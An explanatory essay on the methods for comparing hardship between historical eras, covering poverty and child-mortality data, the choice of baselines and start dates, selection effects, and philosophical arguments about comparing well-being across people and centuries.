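# Comparing hardship across historical eras: methods, baselines and selection effects

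## What a comparison between eras involves

A comparison of hardship between eras is a judgement that people in one period lived worse than people in another. Economists and historians base these judgements on evidence such as wages, skeletons and burial records, and they can reach opposite conclusions about the same period, as they have about the centuries before 1800. According to Max Roser's *Extreme poverty*, published by Our World in Data, most of humanity had always lived in deep poverty, and three-quarters of the world was still extremely poor in 1820. Sullivan and Hickel (2023), in *Capitalism and extreme poverty*, reject the idea that nearly everyone was destitute. They find that an unskilled town labourer could usually keep a family of four above the poverty line, except in times of famine, war or dispossession.

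Forecasters compare eras because a long record of improvement is a common reason to expect more of it. In *Has Life Gotten Better?*, Karnofsky asks whether improvement is a deep pattern that follows from growing knowledge or an unstable feature of the last few centuries. Only a deep pattern would give much reason for confidence. Muehlhauser, who came to the subject from philanthropy, wanted to judge how much a future development might matter, such as a cure for cancer or AI that automates most human labour. *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* was a first step, an attempt to measure the largest change on record. Policy writers usually work with shorter spans. The UN's first Millennium Development Goal was to halve extreme poverty in developing countries between 1990 and 2015. In *Global extreme poverty*, the economic historian Moatsos finds that whether the world succeeded depends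 on how one treats the Chinese data from before 1995. Projections also depend on the choice of years. UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026) estimates that mortality among children under five fell by 3.9% a year between 2000 and 2015 and by 1.5% a year after that. It would halve in about 18 years at the earlier pace and in about 46 at the later one.

### The poor person and the king

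Anyone who claims that one era was worse than another has to choose which people, dates, indicator, baseline, and surviving records to use. An *indicator* is something measurable, such as a death rate, that serves as evidence of how well people lived. A *baseline* is the level an era is judged against. It can come from another date, a fixed standard such as a poverty line, another population, or an estimate of what would otherwise have happened. In everyday comparisons, people tend to specify one or two of these five choices and leave the listener to guess the rest.

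One comparison between eras is the claim that a poor person today lives better than a medieval king. David Henderson and Charles Hooper made a version of this claim in a 2004 article, part of which Econlib (2011) reprinted. They wrote that Louis XIV of France needed a greenhouse to eat oranges, while poor Americans can eat one every day, and that Edward III of England lived in a dark, cold castle and had to summon musicians if he wanted music. Krzyzanowski (2026) makes much the same comparison for middle-class people in rich countries in *I live better than Louis XIV*.

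Henderson and Hooper compared medieval kings with Americans below the official US poverty line, who lived on up to $23.50 a day, and excluded the few hundred thousand who were homeless. The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day in 2021 prices, and Currency News' *Has extreme poverty really plunged since the 1980s?* (2025) puts their share of the world's population at about 10%. The argument from refrigerators and year-round oranges is much weaker for them. A king is also a very poor stand-in for an era. Friedman, in *The Utility of Wealth and the Distribution Of Income*, describes the typical medieval peasant as sharing an unheated one-room cottage with the whole family, and notes that even people of average means sometimes starved. The claim that poor Americans live better than those peasants did is a separate one, and far easier to support.

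The dates are imprecise too. Edward III reigned from 1327 to 1377, Louis XIV died in 1715, and Henderson and Hooper also mention the kings and queens of 200 years ago. Royal lives changed a great deal over that period. In the 1600s, members of the British royal family had a life expectancy at birth of about 25 years, some ten years less than ordinary English families. In the 1700s, they had a life expectancy of about 49 years, more than ten years longer than ordinary people. By this one measure, royals went from being worse off than commoners to better off within a century or so.

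Henderson and Hooper chose goods and comforts as their indicator, and later inventions made most of these cheap. A king also had land, power and servants, and as Friedman points out, the medieval rich could hand most of their routine problems to other people. A poor American can't do that, so someone who counted servants would rank the king higher.

Comparing child mortality would probably support Henderson and Hooper's view. The usual list gives Edward III and his queen, Philippa of Hainault, thirteen children, of whom four died before the age of five, or about 310 per 1,000. UNICEF lists 20 countries where the under-five mortality rate in 2024 was above 60 per 1,000. One family is a tiny sample, and two of the four deaths fell in 1348, the year the Black Death reached England. National rates also cover rich and poor children together, so they understate the danger to the poorest. Still,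 310 is about five times 60, so the comparison would hold even if these figures were well off.

Most of the political argument is about which baseline to use. Buchanan (2014), in *Living Like Kings and Not Loving It (The Inequality List, Part 2)*, argues that if poverty means living worse than Louis XIV, it could equally mean living worse than people did before the Bronze Age, and then hardly anyone alive would count as poor. Buchanan adds that, by the same reasoning, if a government made today's rich and poor trade places, the newly poor would have no grounds for complaint, because they would still live more comfortably than medieval princes. Both objections are compatible with the factual claim about oranges and plumbing. One can accept that a poor American has better light and heating than Edward III had and still call that person poor by present standards, the baseline Buchanan prefers.

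Finally, chroniclers wrote about Edward's household, but nobody kept a register of peasant burials in the 1340s. Even the royal list is uncertain, since one of the four dead children, Thomas of Windsor, may be a chroniclers' invention (without him the figure is three deaths among twelve children, or 250 per 1,000). Most kings had to survive childhood before they could take the throne, so a comparison with kings leaves out the princes who died in infancy. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises because the cases we can observe differ from those we cannot.

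### Rates, averages and what an indicator misses

Some of the worst confusion in this field comes from mixing up rates and counts. A count is a number of people, and a rate is that number divided by the size of the population. Moatsos estimates that 757 million people lived in extreme poverty in 1820 and 764 million in 2018, so the count barely changed. Over the same period the rate fell from 76% to 10%, because the world's population grew more than sevenfold. The rate is the better guide to how likely a person was to be poor, which is usually what people mean when they ask whether an era was hard to live in. The count matters for questions such as how many people need help this year.

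Averages cause a similar problem because they don't show the *distribution*, which is how the total is spread among people. Suppose ten people live on $2 a day and ten on $20, for an average of $11. If the poorer ten drop to $1 and the richer ten rise to $30, the average rises to $15.50 even though half the population has lost half its income. Muehlhauser tracks extreme poverty alongside average income partly because an extra $500 does far more for someone on $2 a day than for someone on $50,000 a year. In very poor countries, the average can be informative by itself. Our World in Data puts average income in Madagascar at $1.60 a day, below the $2.15 extreme poverty line then in use, so everyone there would have been extremely poor even if income had been divided equally.

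The number of people counted as poor depends heavily on where the poverty line is set, even when their lives are the same. According to Our World in Data, 84% of the world's people live below the roughly $30 a day that rich countries use as a poverty line, while close to one in ten live below $2.15 a day.

The choice of starting date affects a comparison in the same way. A chart of Chinese incomes that begins in 1820 leaves out a 43% fall in output per person between 1700 and 1820, a figure Sullivan and Hickel take from the standard historical series. They argue that even readers who trust output per person as a measure of poverty would reach a different conclusion if the chart began earlier, though they do not consider it a sound measure themselves.

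An indicator can diverge from what it is meant to measure. Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of output, mostly captures goods and services that people sell. If a landowner fences off a forest and cuts it for timber, GDP rises, but the figures may never have included the food and fuel that villagers used to gather there. In the Philippines under Spanish rule, GDP per person grew by more than 15% between 1820 and 1902, while parish records from the same period point to rising mortality. Someone who saw only the GDP figures would conclude that life had improved. Some indicators are linked even less directly to what they stand for. Muehlhauser wanted a long-run measure of how much technology empowers people and used a historian's scores for war-making capacity, reasoning that a society able to fly bombs across the world can also fly passengers and cargo.

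Selection effects are harder to spot than any of this because the missing cases are, by definition, not in the data. In *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?*, Karnofsky notes that European homicide rates start to fall almost as soon as the charts begin, around 1300. He guesses that whatever led some places to record killings carefully also led them to take measures against killing. If that guess is right, the places with good records were never typical of their time. Coverage is still uneven in UNICEF's data, where high-income countries have 1% of the world's under-five deaths but supply 22% of the data points for 1990 to 2024, while low-income countries have 31% of the deaths and supply 14% of the data points.

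### When each kind of evidence begins

Karnofsky recorded the starting dates of 73 figures in the part of Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* that argues the world has improved. Six of them start before 1700, and only one, on the size of the world economy, starts before 1300. Karnofsky says this is not a criticism of the book, because Pinker was writing about the centuries since the Enlightenment. More generally, most systematic data comes from after 1700, and little comes from before about 1300. The dates below are approximate and skewed toward countries that started collecting data early.

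| Evidence | Roughly when it begins | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Skeletons | Prehistory | Height, some diseases, approximate age at death |
| Wages and prices | 13th century in England; 1924 for an international survey | What a day's work could buy |
| Court records | About 1300 in a few European countries | Homicides |
| Parish registers | 1538 in England | Baptisms, marriages and burials |
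| Censuses | 1749 in Sweden, 1790 in the US, 1801 in Britain | Number of people, later with more detail |
| Household surveys | About 1950 in many countries; near-global from the 1980s | Income or spending, and its distribution |
| Happiness surveys | 1940s in the US; most countries only since about 2005 | People's own ratings of their lives |

Skeletons provide the earliest evidence, but they are also the hardest to interpret. Karnofsky cites archaeological studies that put prehistoric life expectancy near 20 years, and a paper that finds about 35 years among hunter-gatherers of recent times. The paper suggests that the methods for estimating age from old bones are biased. If so, much of the apparent 15-year gap comes from the type of evidence rather than from a difference in lifespan. Even skeletal evidence is scarcer for the period between the first farmers and about 1300, which Karnofsky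 calls the "mystery period".

Wage and price records allow something closer to a modern comparison. Outside the Beltway's *Medieval England More Prosperous Than Today's Poorest Nations* describes a University of Warwick study of the English economy from 1270 onwards, which found that medieval English living standards were well above bare subsistence and above those in many of today's poor countries. But England is unusually well documented, and most of the world has no similar records until the twentieth century. The International Labour Organization began collecting food prices in 16 capital cities in 1924, and Moatsos can use those early returns for only about 14% of the world's population.

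Clergymen recorded burials in parish registers but did not count living parishioners, so a historian who wants a death rate has to estimate the population separately. Censuses provide that count. Household surveys, which came later still, are needed to calculate a poverty rate because they show how income is distributed. Moatsos explains that, for lack of such surveys, nobody tried to measure global poverty until World Bank researchers did so in the late 1970s.

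No global poverty rate for 1820 comes from asking people at the time what they earned or ate. Moatsos uses national accounts to project incomes back from later surveys, and rates the 1820 data as low quality in all eight regions of the world. Sullivan and Hickel use wages, heights and mortality instead of national accounts, but their wage series describe unskilled labourers in towns, at a time when most people lived in the countryside. The series also generally assume 250 days of paid work a year. The two sides therefore use different records of different people, which partly explains how they can disagree so sharply about the same period.

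Many parts of life have no long-run data series. Muehlhauser found no usable long-run measure of how people felt about their lives, or of trust and friendship. Karnofsky listed 16 aspects of life and tried to give a trend for each between the start of farming and 1800. He marked eight of them "Unknown", including mental health, the treatment of children and job satisfaction.

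## Whether lives in different eras can be compared at all

A farmer in England in 1300 might have had six children and buried three before they turned five. He would have grieved, but he would also have expected to lose some, because nearly every family he knew had. Most people today would say his life was harder than that of a farmer whose six children all grew up. Sceptics reply that this judgement rests on untestable assumptions, or that there is no common scale for ranking the two lives.

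### Three accounts of a good life

Philosophers use *well-being* to mean how well a life goes for the person living it. They usually sort theories of well-being into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being*.

Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham measured both by how long they last and how intense they are. On this view, the farmer's expectations matter only if they changed what he felt. The deaths harmed him less than the same deaths would harm a parent today if his expectations shortened his grief, but more if they made him spend every winter dreading the next fever.

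On a desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Even if the farmer expected to lose some of his six children, he presumably wanted them all to live, so the three deaths frustrated some of his strongest desires. The verdict would change if hardship had led him to hope only for one son to take over the land. To deal with such cases, some philosophers consider the desires a person would have if fully informed. A standard example is a monk, raised in a monastery from early childhood, who turns down work as a cook or gardener outside because he has no idea what those lives are like. Similarly, the farmer had no idea what it was like to live in a village where almost every child grows up.

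Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. If family ties belong on the list, a farmer who lost the company of three grown children suffered a loss that his calm doesn't reduce. Critics call this elitist because it lets a philosopher overrule the farmer about his own life. A hybrid theory partly avoids this problem by counting the listed goods only when the person also enjoys or wants them.

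The farmer's three dead children were the main victims, though. They missed nearly everything that a hedonist or an objective list theorist counts as good, and their father's composure made no difference to them. A desire theorist has more trouble explaining their loss, because a baby wants little beyond being fed. Karnofsky finds each of the three theories unsatisfactory alone and judges well-being by a mix of them, which is one reason to track things as different as hunger and friendship.

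### The sceptics

The best-known argument against comparing two people's satisfaction comes from the economist Lionel Robbins. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) attacked the common argument that moving a pound from a rich man to a poor man raises total satisfaction because the poor man values an extra pound more.

Robbins accepts that observers can test whether one person, A, prefers one thing to another by asking A or watching what A chooses. But he argues that they can't test whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000. A and B may each insist on being the more satisfied, a blood test would measure only blood, and neither man can look into the other's mind. Robbins imagines a visitor from another civilisation who claims that his caste gets ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as a lower caste does.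 His hosts could call the claim hateful, but they could not prove it wrong. Their own belief that people in similar circumstances get similar satisfaction is also a convention. Bentham had earlier had the same worry about adding up happiness. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, quotes his remark that one might as well add apples to pears.

The argument is stronger for comparisons between eras, since nobody can interview the farmer. It also casts doubt on Muehlhauser's assumption that extra money does more for the poor. Robbins had a similar doubt about comparing prices over time. If bread cost 8d last year and 6d this year, that alone doesn't show that bread is less scarce, because a price is meaningful only relative to other prices at the same date. Yet he thought index numbers, which combine many prices into one figure, were very useful in practice for interpreting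 history, as long as people recognised the arbitrary assumptions behind them.

Even someone who could read minds might be unable to rank two eras, because the goods in them may be *incommensurable*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses the term to mean that neither of two things is better and they aren't equally good. Suppose the farmer had a secure faith and a village that turned out for every funeral, while an office worker today has neither but can expect to reach 80 in good health. Many people would hesitate to call either life better, and they would still hesitate if the office worker got one more healthy year. But if the two lives had been exactly equal, the extra year would have made the office worker's life better. Philosophers call this the small improvement argument, and they conclude that the two lives were never equal.

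Philosophers disagree about what the hesitation means. It may come from ignorance, or from the vagueness of "better", which has borderline cases, as "bald" does. Derek Parfit thought some things were only roughly equal. Ruth Chang argues that two things can be *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Her argument can be applied to the farmer by supposing that his life gets worse in small steps until it is plainly worse than the office worker's. One small step in a single respect is unlikely to have made two incomparable lives comparable, so they must have been comparable from the start. Other philosophers reject this reasoning, but the dispute is about close cases, and a large enough difference can still settle which life is better.

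Incommensurability also mainly affects overall verdicts. Two careers that are impossible to rank as sources of purpose may still be easy to rank by financial security. Similarly, we can compare the farmer's chance of losing a child with the office worker's without deciding what faith is worth.

Historians often raise a different objection, that we should judge a life by the standards of its own time. The farmer may have cared most about receiving the last rites, keeping his land in the family and standing well with his neighbours. Someone who looks only at income and life expectancy could miss most of what he valued. Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, cites the philosopher Serene Khader's related warning that outsiders may fail to recognise flourishing in a culture or class unlike their own. Karnofsky thinks it could take years, perhaps lifetimes,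 to form a good picture of a single 20-year period in one place.

The historian's objection is sound advice about method, but it goes too far if it means that no standard applies across eras. That claim would also rule out saying that medieval people lived just as well as we do, and it would require a separate theory of well-being for each era. Some philosophers defend separate theories for adults and children, or for humans and other animals, but the most common view is that one theory fits everyone. The standards of different eras also overlap. Medieval parents carried sick children to saints' shrines and prayed for them to recover, so a child's death was a misfortune by their standards as well as ours.

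Adaptation also casts doubt on what people say about their own hardship. The philosopher Jon Elster compared one form of it to the fox in the fable, who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Nussbaum describes an Indian woman named Jayamma, who supported her children through her labour while her husband spent his earnings on himself. She didn't protest, because to her this was simply how things were. If people in every era come to terms with what they have, contentment could be much the same in 1300 and today despite very different conditions. This could mean that the hardship mattered less than it seems to, or that contentment is a poor guide to hardship.

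Khader reserves the term *adaptive preference* for a preference that conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, was formed in bad conditions, and would probably not have been formed in good ones. The farmer does not clearly fit this definition. He adapted his expectations, but his wish for his children to live was consistent with his flourishing, so a desire theorist can count it in full. Jayamma is a harder case, because she seems to have had no wish for a different arrangement.

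### Changing places, and comparing without exact measurement

John Harsanyi, an economist who spent decades on this problem, answered Robbins with an imagined exchange of places. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, points out that people compare satisfactions all the time, for example when deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. To do this properly, one imagines having the other person's psychology as well as their circumstances. In simplified notation:

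*U* = *V*(*A*, *R*)

Here *U* is the person's utility, or level of satisfaction, and *A* is the set of resources, economic and otherwise, available to them. *R* is the set of psychological traits that genes, education and experience have given them. *V* is the set of psychological laws that turn circumstances and traits into satisfaction, which Harsanyi assumes are the same for everyone. The exercise is to work out what someone with the farmer's faith, habits and losses would feel in his cottage, not what a visitor from the 2020s would feel there.

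Nobody knows the exact form of *V*, so every answer is an estimate. Harsanyi expected significant errors when the other person's culture is very different, but a mistaken estimate can still be meaningful. He thought economists had greatly exaggerated the difficulty of comparing ordinary pleasures and calamities. Comparing enjoyment of very esoteric abstract art might be impossible, because an outsider can't tell whether its admirers really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves. Hunger and the death of a child are ordinary calamities, but the comfort the farmer took from Mass may be harder to compare, like enjoyment of the abstract art.

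Nobody has tested whether *V* is the same for everyone, as Robbins could point out, but a doubt this general would affect nearly everything people believe about other minds. Robbins himself was less sceptical than that. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997), a reprint of a comment from 1938, he called the practical implications of the disagreement "very slender", and Mises Wire notes that he did not dismiss such comparisons as meaningless. In practice, comparisons are limited by how little we know about individual people in the past, such as farmers in 1300. Harsanyi (1955) argues in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* that the less we know about people's characteristics, the more a comparison depends on value judgements.

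Harsanyi also separates levels of utility from differences in it. Asking whether the farmer was worse off than a farmer today compares levels, while asking whether a good harvest added more to his life than a pay rise adds to someone's life now compares differences. Adding up the effects of two policies on the same people requires only differences, because each person's starting level cancels out. Comparing average well-being in two distant eras requires both, because the eras contain different people and their starting levels don't cancel. Comparing the worst-off person in each era requires only levels.

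Amartya Sen, another economist, doubts that the comparison has to be about mental states. In the Nobel lecture *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) describes how people in lasting poverty or subjection learn to enjoy small achievements and to want only what is feasible. A destitute peasant may become more cheerful this way but is still poor. Sen prefers to compare *capabilities*, the real freedom people have to live in ways they have reason to value. This partly answers the historian's objection. A villager in 1300 and an office worker today need very different goods to take part in the life of their community, but one can still ask whether each was able to do so.

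Sen's approach requires somebody to decide which capabilities matter, which again invites the charge of élitism. Nussbaum accepts this drawback in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), arguing that anyone who defends universal norms has to treat some desires as more central than others, and that some existing preferences are a bad basis for policy.

Sen's most useful point for comparing eras is that a comparison can be sound without being exact. *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (Sen 1970) set out how people's welfare could be partly comparable, when economists had mostly assumed it was either fully comparable or not comparable at all. Sen's Nobel lecture gives the example of Nero, whose pleasure at the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined losses of the other Romans. Even if Nero gained a thousand times as much as the average victim lost, the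 total loss would be larger as long as there were more than a thousand victims, so the comparison doesn't require an exact rate of exchange between Nero's feelings and theirs.

The same reasoning applies to the farmer. If 300 of every 1,000 children in his village died before the age of five, against 60 per 1,000 in one of the harder-hit countries today, the village had five times as many deaths per child born. It could have had less grief per child born only if parents in 1300 felt less than a fifth as much grief at each death as parents do today. That seems very unlikely, even if we are unsure about almost everything else to do with medieval grief.

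Comparisons like this one produce a *partial ranking*, which orders some pairs of eras and leaves others unranked. The easiest pairs to rank are those in which one era *dominates* the other, meaning that it is at least as good on every indicator and better on at least one.

### Choosing an era to be born in

People often compare eras by asking which one you would choose to be born in. In a similar philosophical thought experiment, a soul waiting in heaven chooses between 80 years of fulfilling human life and the life of a barely sentient oyster, which can last as long as the soul likes. If Bentham was right, a long enough oyster life must be the better choice, which many people refuse to believe. Unlike the soul, someone choosing an era should not know which life they will get, because they could then choose an era for its best lives.

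The economists William Vickrey (1945) and Harsanyi (1953) independently proposed judging a society as though one had an equal chance of being anyone in it. Under Harsanyi's exchange of places, one would judge each position by what the person in it would feel. England in 1300 had roughly five million people and about ten earls, so the chance of being an earl, or an earl's wife or child, would be something like one in 100,000. Perhaps half of country people were legally unfree.

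People who imagine having an equal chance of being anyone in an era can still disagree about which era to choose. Suppose that in one era nine people have a well-being of 10 and one has a well-being of 1, while in another all ten have a well-being of 5. Harsanyi, who went by the average, would choose the unequal era, because its average is 9.1 rather than 5. The philosopher John Rawls, who judged a society by its worst-off members, would choose the equal one.

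Most people also imagine living in the past with their own tastes, so they would miss coffee and hot showers. The farmer had never heard of coffee, so on a hedonist or desire theory its absence did not make his life worse, whereas toothache hurt whether or not he had heard of dentists. A villager judging the present could have the same bias, and a devout one might reject it because of its empty churches. John Stuart Mill thought that two pleasures should be compared by competent judges who had experienced both. Nobody has lived in both 1300 and the 2020s, and a modern person choosing between them knows about as much about the farmer's village as the monk knew about life outside the monastery.

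The other common mistake is to imagine arriving in the past as an adult, usually a well-off one. Someone who pictures life in 1300 from the age of 25 leaves out the most dangerous years. Comparisons with kings have the same selection effect. A fair choice between eras starts at birth and, on the figures assumed for the farmer's village, includes a 30% chance of dying before the age of five.

### Which comparisons survive

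A comparison between eras is reliable when it concerns something that people in both eras plainly cared about and the gap is too large for differences in temperament to reverse. Parents in England in 1300 were far more likely to bury a child than parents there today, a claim that requires no theory of well-being. The claim that child deaths caused more suffering then requires the further assumption that medieval grief was more than a small fraction of ours, but it is still sound. Similar claims about hunger, pain and violence can be sound if the records are good enough.

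Lives in different eras can't be compared by precise totals of wellbeing. Saying that life is now four times as good as in 1300 would require a common unit and a common zero point for everyone in both eras, and nobody has either. Claims that people in 1300 were content or miserable also fail, because a farmer's acceptance of his losses doesn't show that he was happy, and a modern reader's horror at them doesn't show that he was miserable.

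Whether one era can be judged better than another overall depends on how large the differences between them are. Suppose England has gained health and food since 1300 but lost faith and close-knit villages. Anyone who thinks 1300 was better has to value faith and close-knit villages more than the survival of nearly three in ten children, and few people would. Between 1750 and 1850 health changed far less, so a modest disagreement about how much community matters could reverse the verdict.

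## Choosing the baseline and the people to count

In Africa, 27.6% of people were undernourished in 1990–92 and 20.0% in 2014–16, according to *The State of Food Insecurity in the World* (2015) from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). The FAO counts people as undernourished if their usual food energy intake is below a set minimum. Africa had improved on its own past but fallen further behind Asia, where the share dropped from 23.6% to 12.1% over the same years. Africa's population had also grown so much that the number of undernourished people there rose from 182 million to 233 million. These comparisons give different impressions because they use different baselines or count people differently.

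### Five baselines

Most comparisons between eras use one of five baselines.

| Baseline | Question it answers | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier date | Has life improved since then? | The chosen date was unusually good or bad |
| A fixed standard | How many people lacked a set minimum? | The minimum is too low to register later kinds of hardship |
| The standards of the time | Could people live decently in the eyes of their neighbours? | The whole society gets richer or poorer together |
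| Another population at the same time | Did anyone do better with the same knowledge? | The two populations had very different climates, diseases or resources |
| A counterfactual | Did a particular event or policy make life better or worse? | Nobody can observe the alternative |

People often confuse conditions at an earlier date with a counterfactual. Suppose income per person rises by 10% under a new government but would have risen by 30% under the old one. People are better off than before the change but worse off than they would have been without it.

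Philosophers similarly disagree about whether being harmed means being worse off than before, worse off than one would otherwise have been, or simply badly off. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh prefers the first view to the second but finds that it misses some harms, such as those to a person born into slavery, who may never have been better off. Unruh therefore combines it with the third view, which is close to using a fixed standard.

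Counterfactuals are easy to get wrong even with good data. FAO estimated that the world had 216 million fewer hungry people in 2014–16 than in 1990–92, and added that, given population growth of 1.9 billion, about two billion people had been "freed from a likely state of hunger". Two billion is roughly the sum of those two numbers, so FAO seems to have assumed that every additional person would have gone hungry. If the share of hungry people had instead stayed at its 1990–92 level of 18.6%, about 1.36 billion people would have been hungry in 2014–16. The actual number was 795 million, so on this assumption about 560 million people escaped hunger.

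Historians who estimate famine deaths also need a counterfactual, because they have to assume a normal death rate. They can check that rate against similar places that escaped the famine if the period is a few years, but over centuries it becomes guesswork. In *Baselines for Determining Harm*, the philosopher Thomas Pogge responds to a critic who thinks nobody knows enough to compare today's poverty with poverty in a world that Europeans never conquered. Pogge is happy to accept this, because it also stops anyone from arguing that poverty would have been just as bad without the conquest.

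### Start dates

The best-known chart of world poverty starts in 1820. Sullivan and Hickel object that this leaves out more than 300 years of capitalism, which they date from the late 15th and early 16th centuries. They cite figures showing that output per person fell by 21% in Poland and 26% in India between 1600 and 1820. From 1700 to 1820 it fell by 28% in Peru, 32% in Mexico and 56% in South Africa.

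India's output per person was 26% lower in 1820 than in 1600, so it had to grow by 35% to return to its 1600 level. A chart that starts in 1820 makes this recovery look like new progress because it leaves out the earlier decline. According to Sullivan and Hickel, China and India did not regain their earlier peaks until the 1960s and 1970s.

Starting in 1500 or 1600 has problems too. Indian wages were much higher around 1600 than in 1810, so a series that starts in 1600 probably starts near a high point. The decline was also slow, at about 0.14% a year, so a moderate error in the estimate for 1600 could account for much of it. In much of western Europe, labourers' wages were still unusually high in 1500 because the Black Death had made workers scarce. Those wages would probably have fallen as the population recovered, with or without capitalism.

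Recent start dates can matter just as much. Measured by the share of people who can't afford the cheapest local basket of basic goods, poverty in China was 0.2% in 1990, 68% in 1995 and 24% in 2005. It rose sharply if the comparison starts in 1990, but fell by nearly two-thirds if it starts in 1995. Moatsos, who produced these figures, doubts the one for 1990 because shops may not have had the goods at official prices.

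Choosing the start date to suit the question, before looking at the data, helps avoid these problems. Someone judging British rule in India should start shortly before it began, which in Bengal means the 1750s. It is also better to average several years, as FAO does with 1990–92, so that one bad harvest doesn't set the baseline. Researchers should tell readers if the date turns out to be a peak or a trough, or if the type of record changes soon after it. The standard poverty chart, for instance, uses household surveys from 1981 onwards and national accounts for earlier years. Researchers should also repeat the comparison with several other start dates to check whether the conclusion depends mostly on the date chosen.

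### Fixed and moving standards

A fixed standard doesn't depend on a start date, but someone has to decide what it includes. In Book V of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith defined necessaries as what people need to stay alive and whatever custom makes it shameful to go without. Smith supposed that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but in most of Europe in the 1770s a day labourer would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Custom had made leather shoes a necessity for both sexes in England, for men only in Scotland, and for nobody in France. Smith considered beer a luxury everywhere because nobody lost respect by not drinking it.

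By Smith's test, an English labourer was poor if he had no linen shirt, but a Roman was not. The sociologist Peter Townsend went further and argued that needs depend so much on society that the idea of absolute need no longer holds. Sen (1983) disagrees in *Poor, Relatively Speaking*. On Sen's reading, the labourer wants to avoid shame altogether, not to be less ashamed than his neighbours. The need stays the same while the goods that meet it change, as with Sen's capabilities.

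Estimates of poverty in post-war Britain depended heavily on the standard used. In York, the share of working-class people below a fixed poverty line fell from 31% in 1936 to less than 3% in 1951. The Labour government told voters in 1950 that "destitution has been banished". Townsend then used a line 40% above the basic level of state assistance, plus rent, and found that one in seven Britons was poor in 1960. Sen accepts that the fall in York was real but thinks it was far too little to justify declaring victory.

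Purely relative standards, which measure the gap between the poor and everyone else, can fail badly in a crisis. During the Dutch "hunger winter" of 1944–45, starvation was so widespread that such a standard could have missed much of it. Standards based on government benefits can mislead when the benefits change. Researchers in Britain often counted people as poor if their income was below the benefit level, so raising benefits also raised the number of people counted as poor.

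For comparisons between eras, this suggests using fixed standards for hunger, pain and early death, which hurt in much the same way in any century, and using the customs of the time to judge whether someone could appear in public without shame. Historians need both, since they would miss the English labourer's shame if they used only fixed standards and could miss a famine if they judged everything by the customs of the time.

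### Hardship that people could have prevented

In *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research*, Galtung (1969) proposed judging a society by the gap between how people live and how they could live with the knowledge and resources of their time. He called whatever causes this gap "violence", even if nobody intends harm. Someone who died of tuberculosis in the 18th century was probably not a victim of violence by this definition, because the death might have been unavoidable. Someone who dies of it today is a victim, because medicine can prevent the death. Galtung also wrote that a life expectancy of 30 was not a sign of violence in the Neolithic but would be one now.

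The gap between how people live and how they could live can widen even while everyone's life improves, because what is possible may improve faster. Suppose people in the farmer's village in 1300, who lost 300 of every 1,000 young children, could have saved 40 of them, for example by sharing grain more evenly. In a country that loses 60 per 1,000 today, about 55 of those deaths are preventable, because the safest countries lose fewer than 5. Child mortality has fallen by 80% by a fixed standard, but preventable deaths have risen from 40 to 55 per 1,000.

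The second result depends heavily on the guess about how many children villagers could have saved in 1300. If they could have saved 80 rather than 40, preventable deaths have fallen since then. Galtung's definition also counts knowledge and resources that a small group keeps for itself, so one has to decide whether a lord's full granary was available to the village. The best evidence of what was possible usually comes from another population at the same time. If neighbouring villages with similar land lost only 220 children per 1,000, a village that lost 300 per 1,000 could probably have saved about 80 of them.

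If we treat Galtung's gap as a measure of hardship, then hardship increases on the day a scientist discovers a cure, even though no patient is worse off than the day before. Sen's remark that "inescapable poverty is still poverty" points to the same problem. A parent whose child died in 1300 suffered that loss whether or not anyone could have prevented it. A fixed standard is therefore the better guide to how hard life was, while avoidability is more relevant to whether a society failed its members.

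### Shares, totals and averages

Africa's hunger figures are an example of a share falling while the total rises. Some people think shares make large disasters look too small, and the best-known argument about this concerns war.

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Steven Pinker argued that violence has declined, partly by counting deaths relative to world population. The Second World War killed about 55 million people, the highest total on Pinker's list. The list puts the An Lushan revolt in eighth-century China at 36 million deaths, but that was about a sixth of the people then alive, compared with roughly 2% for the Second World War. Scaled to the mid-20th-century population, the revolt's death toll becomes 429 million, the highest on the list, and the Second World War drops to ninth. The figure for the revolt is doubtful, because many historians think it mostly reflects a breakdown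 in census-taking.

Some critics rightly say that a killing is no less terrible because more people are alive elsewhere, but this doesn't make the total number of killings a better measure of how dangerous an era was to live in. The anthropologists Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt raised a more damaging objection to using shares in 2017. They found that larger populations tend to lose a smaller share of their people in war, so a falling share may partly reflect the growth of societies rather than a change in how violent people are.

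Another problem is whom to include in the population. Dividing deaths by the world's population counts people in Argentina as though the fighting in Poland had put them at risk. Poland lost about a sixth of its people in the Second World War, roughly the share of the world's population that Pinker says died in the An Lushan revolt.

A similar choice arises with well-being. Suppose one era has a billion people with a well-being of 10 each, and another has eight billion with a well-being of 2 each. The first has the higher average, but the second has the higher total, 16 billion against 10 billion. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit pointed out that anyone who ranks populations by total well-being must prefer a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living to a smaller one whose lives are excellent. He called this the *repugnant conclusion*.

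Averages can also mislead, because they can rise when badly off people die. In the earlier example of nine people with a well-being of 10 and one with 1, the average would rise from 9.1 to 10 if the tenth person starved, although nobody's life would have improved. Comparing averages from before and after a famine or plague can therefore make a disaster look like progress. An average is still usually more relevant than a total for judging how hard an era was to live in, as long as the dead are counted too.

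Someone who cares most about the worst off should compare a group from each era, such as the poorest tenth, rather than the single worst life. Every era has had children who died in agony, so comparing only the worst lives would make nearly all eras look the same.

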